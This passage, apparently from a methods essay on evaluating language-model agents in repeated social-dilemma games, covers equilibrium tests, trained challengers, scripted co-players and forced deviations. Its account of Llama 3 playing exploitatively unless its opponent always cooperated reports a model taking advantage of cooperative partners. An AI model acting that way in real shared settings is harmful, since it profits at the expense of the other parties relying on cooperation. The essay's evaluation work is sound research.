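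In the "resident" scenarios, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority and the organisers' agents the minority. In the "visitor" scenarios, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to adapt to unfamiliar agents. The final scenarios were new to the teams, and some included co-players that tended not to cooperate. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests that the teams had tuned their agents too closely to the co-players in those scenarios.

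An agent's rank also depended on which other agents it played. When the leading entries played each other, the agent that had come first in the main evaluation came last of six, below the baseline, and the agent that had come fourth came first. These positions are based on Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses. Three other ranking methods put the former leader fourth instead of last, so it lost its lead by every method, even though its code and model hadn't changed. Gemma 2 9B is now much weaker than current models, so the scores are weak evidence about them, but the resident and visitor design would work just as well with them.

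### What a claim of equilibrium requires

Steady play alone does not show that a group has reached an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no agent could earn more by changing its policy while the others kept theirs. A log can't establish this because it contains only what the agents did. To check it, a researcher has to hold the other agents' policies fixed for each agent in turn, find the best response to them, and compare its payoff with what the agent earns.

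Two agents who always take small catches at the pond look stable in the log at 20 each, yet either could earn 20.69 by taking big catches whenever the pond is full. Pairs that share either of two other policies would leave the same log, but the table shows how much the results of deviating would differ. The middle column gives the value of taking one big catch from the full pond and then returning to one's own policy, which the co-player shares in each row.

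| Policy of both agents | Value in the log | Value after one big catch | Value of the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always small | 20 | 20.1 | 20.69 |
| Big only when low | 20 | 16.5 | 20 |
| Threat of big catches forever | 20 | 12.9 | 20 |

The first pair fails the test and the other two pass. In the first pair, the deviating agent gains only 3%, but its patient co-player drops from 20 to 13.79, a loss of 31%. Anyone who claims that an agent is robust should therefore report both how much an opponent can gain and how much the agent can lose.

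If each episode continues with probability 0.9 after every step, total points vary widely because episode lengths do. Detecting a gain of 0.69 by repeatedly playing the deviation and the original policy would take about 12,000 episodes for each policy at the usual 80% power. Estimating the co-player's action probabilities at the few histories that matter, then calculating the best response from them, takes far less sampling. Using the same random endings for both policies also reduces noise in the comparison.

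When a game is too big for anyone to calculate the best response exactly, researchers train a challenger instead. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) froze Solly, a program trained to play Liar's Poker, and trained a small network as a separate challenger for each seat at the table. In the three-player game, each challenger faced two copies of Solly. Against an early version of Solly, the challengers won about one unit of reward per round.

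A challenger that wins proves that the frozen policy is exploitable, but one that fails proves much less, since a better challenger might have succeeded. The same limit applies to Foster's measure of exploitation, which covered only single moves, and to the fixed Advantage Alignment agents of Piche and colleagues, which one kind of learner failed to exploit. In training, agents that practise only against their latest versions can also forget how to beat older ones, so Piche's team kept past versions and drew some opponents from them.

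Disproving an equilibrium is easier, because a single profitable deviation is enough. The Schelling diagrams already show that Luna's cooperative teams are not in equilibrium, because in both games an agent told to look after itself earned more than the cooperators in a fully cooperative team.

### Scripted co-players and forced deviations

Fixed programs make good test partners because their behaviour is known exactly and stays the same for every model. Affonso used 13 of them. Anthropic's larger models cooperated in every round with a program that always cooperates and far less with one that always defects, so their cooperation was not unconditional. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes 100-round games in which Llama 3 was uncooperative and exploitative unless its opponent always cooperated, which a test with only a perfectly cooperative partner would not have revealed.

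A larger panel of opponents is not necessarily better. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 classic strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they did at least as well as tit-for-tat. But a tournament score depends on who else enters, and exploitative players score well against a field full of unconditional cooperators. The same study found that the models adapted to changes in the game less well than people did, so it is worth having some programs change their behaviour halfway through, for example by defecting for three rounds and then cooperating again.

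Forced deviations are useful when the co-player is another model. The harness lets the agents play normally for several steps, then replaces one agent's small catch with a big one and records how the other responds. In the pond game, some of the forced catches should empty the pond, because an agent that follows big-only-when-low responds only to a low pond. A program should control the deviating agent from then on. A model that finds an unexplained big catch in its record might apologise or try to make up for it, and the co-player would then respond to that as well as to the forced catch.

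The same method would show whether Claude benefited from its own cleaning in the mixed OpenCleanup team. A researcher could make Claude's agent stop cleaning at the start of trial 3, with the map and co-players unchanged, and compare its earnings with those in the original run. If the others took over the cleaning, Claude could have collected more apples by leaving it to them. If the river clogged and Claude earned less, its cleaning had benefited Claude as well as the others.

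### When the same group will be deployed

A fair objection to all this testing is that a company planning to manage a fishery with five copies of one model, using the same harness, only needs to know how those five copies behave. It doesn't matter whether their restraint comes from foresight, habit or a shared preference for the first option, or whether a greedy sixth agent could exploit them, if no such agent can get in. Correlated choices are even an advantage here, because the copies' choices will still be correlated after deployment.

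The objection holds for a closed system under one owner, provided that the tests match the conditions of use. This condition is hard to meet because updating the model or rewording the prompt changes all five agents at once, so a habit that keeps the group together can disappear from all of them on the same day. The company also needs enough runs to see rare failures. Even 30 successful seasons in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5% per season.

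The objection fails when the agents belong to different owners. Suppose two firms send their own agents to the pond, and the log shows two patient copies earning 20 each. Either firm can edit its agent's prompt, and the extra 0.69 gives it a reason to do so. If both do, each earns 15.79 instead of 20.
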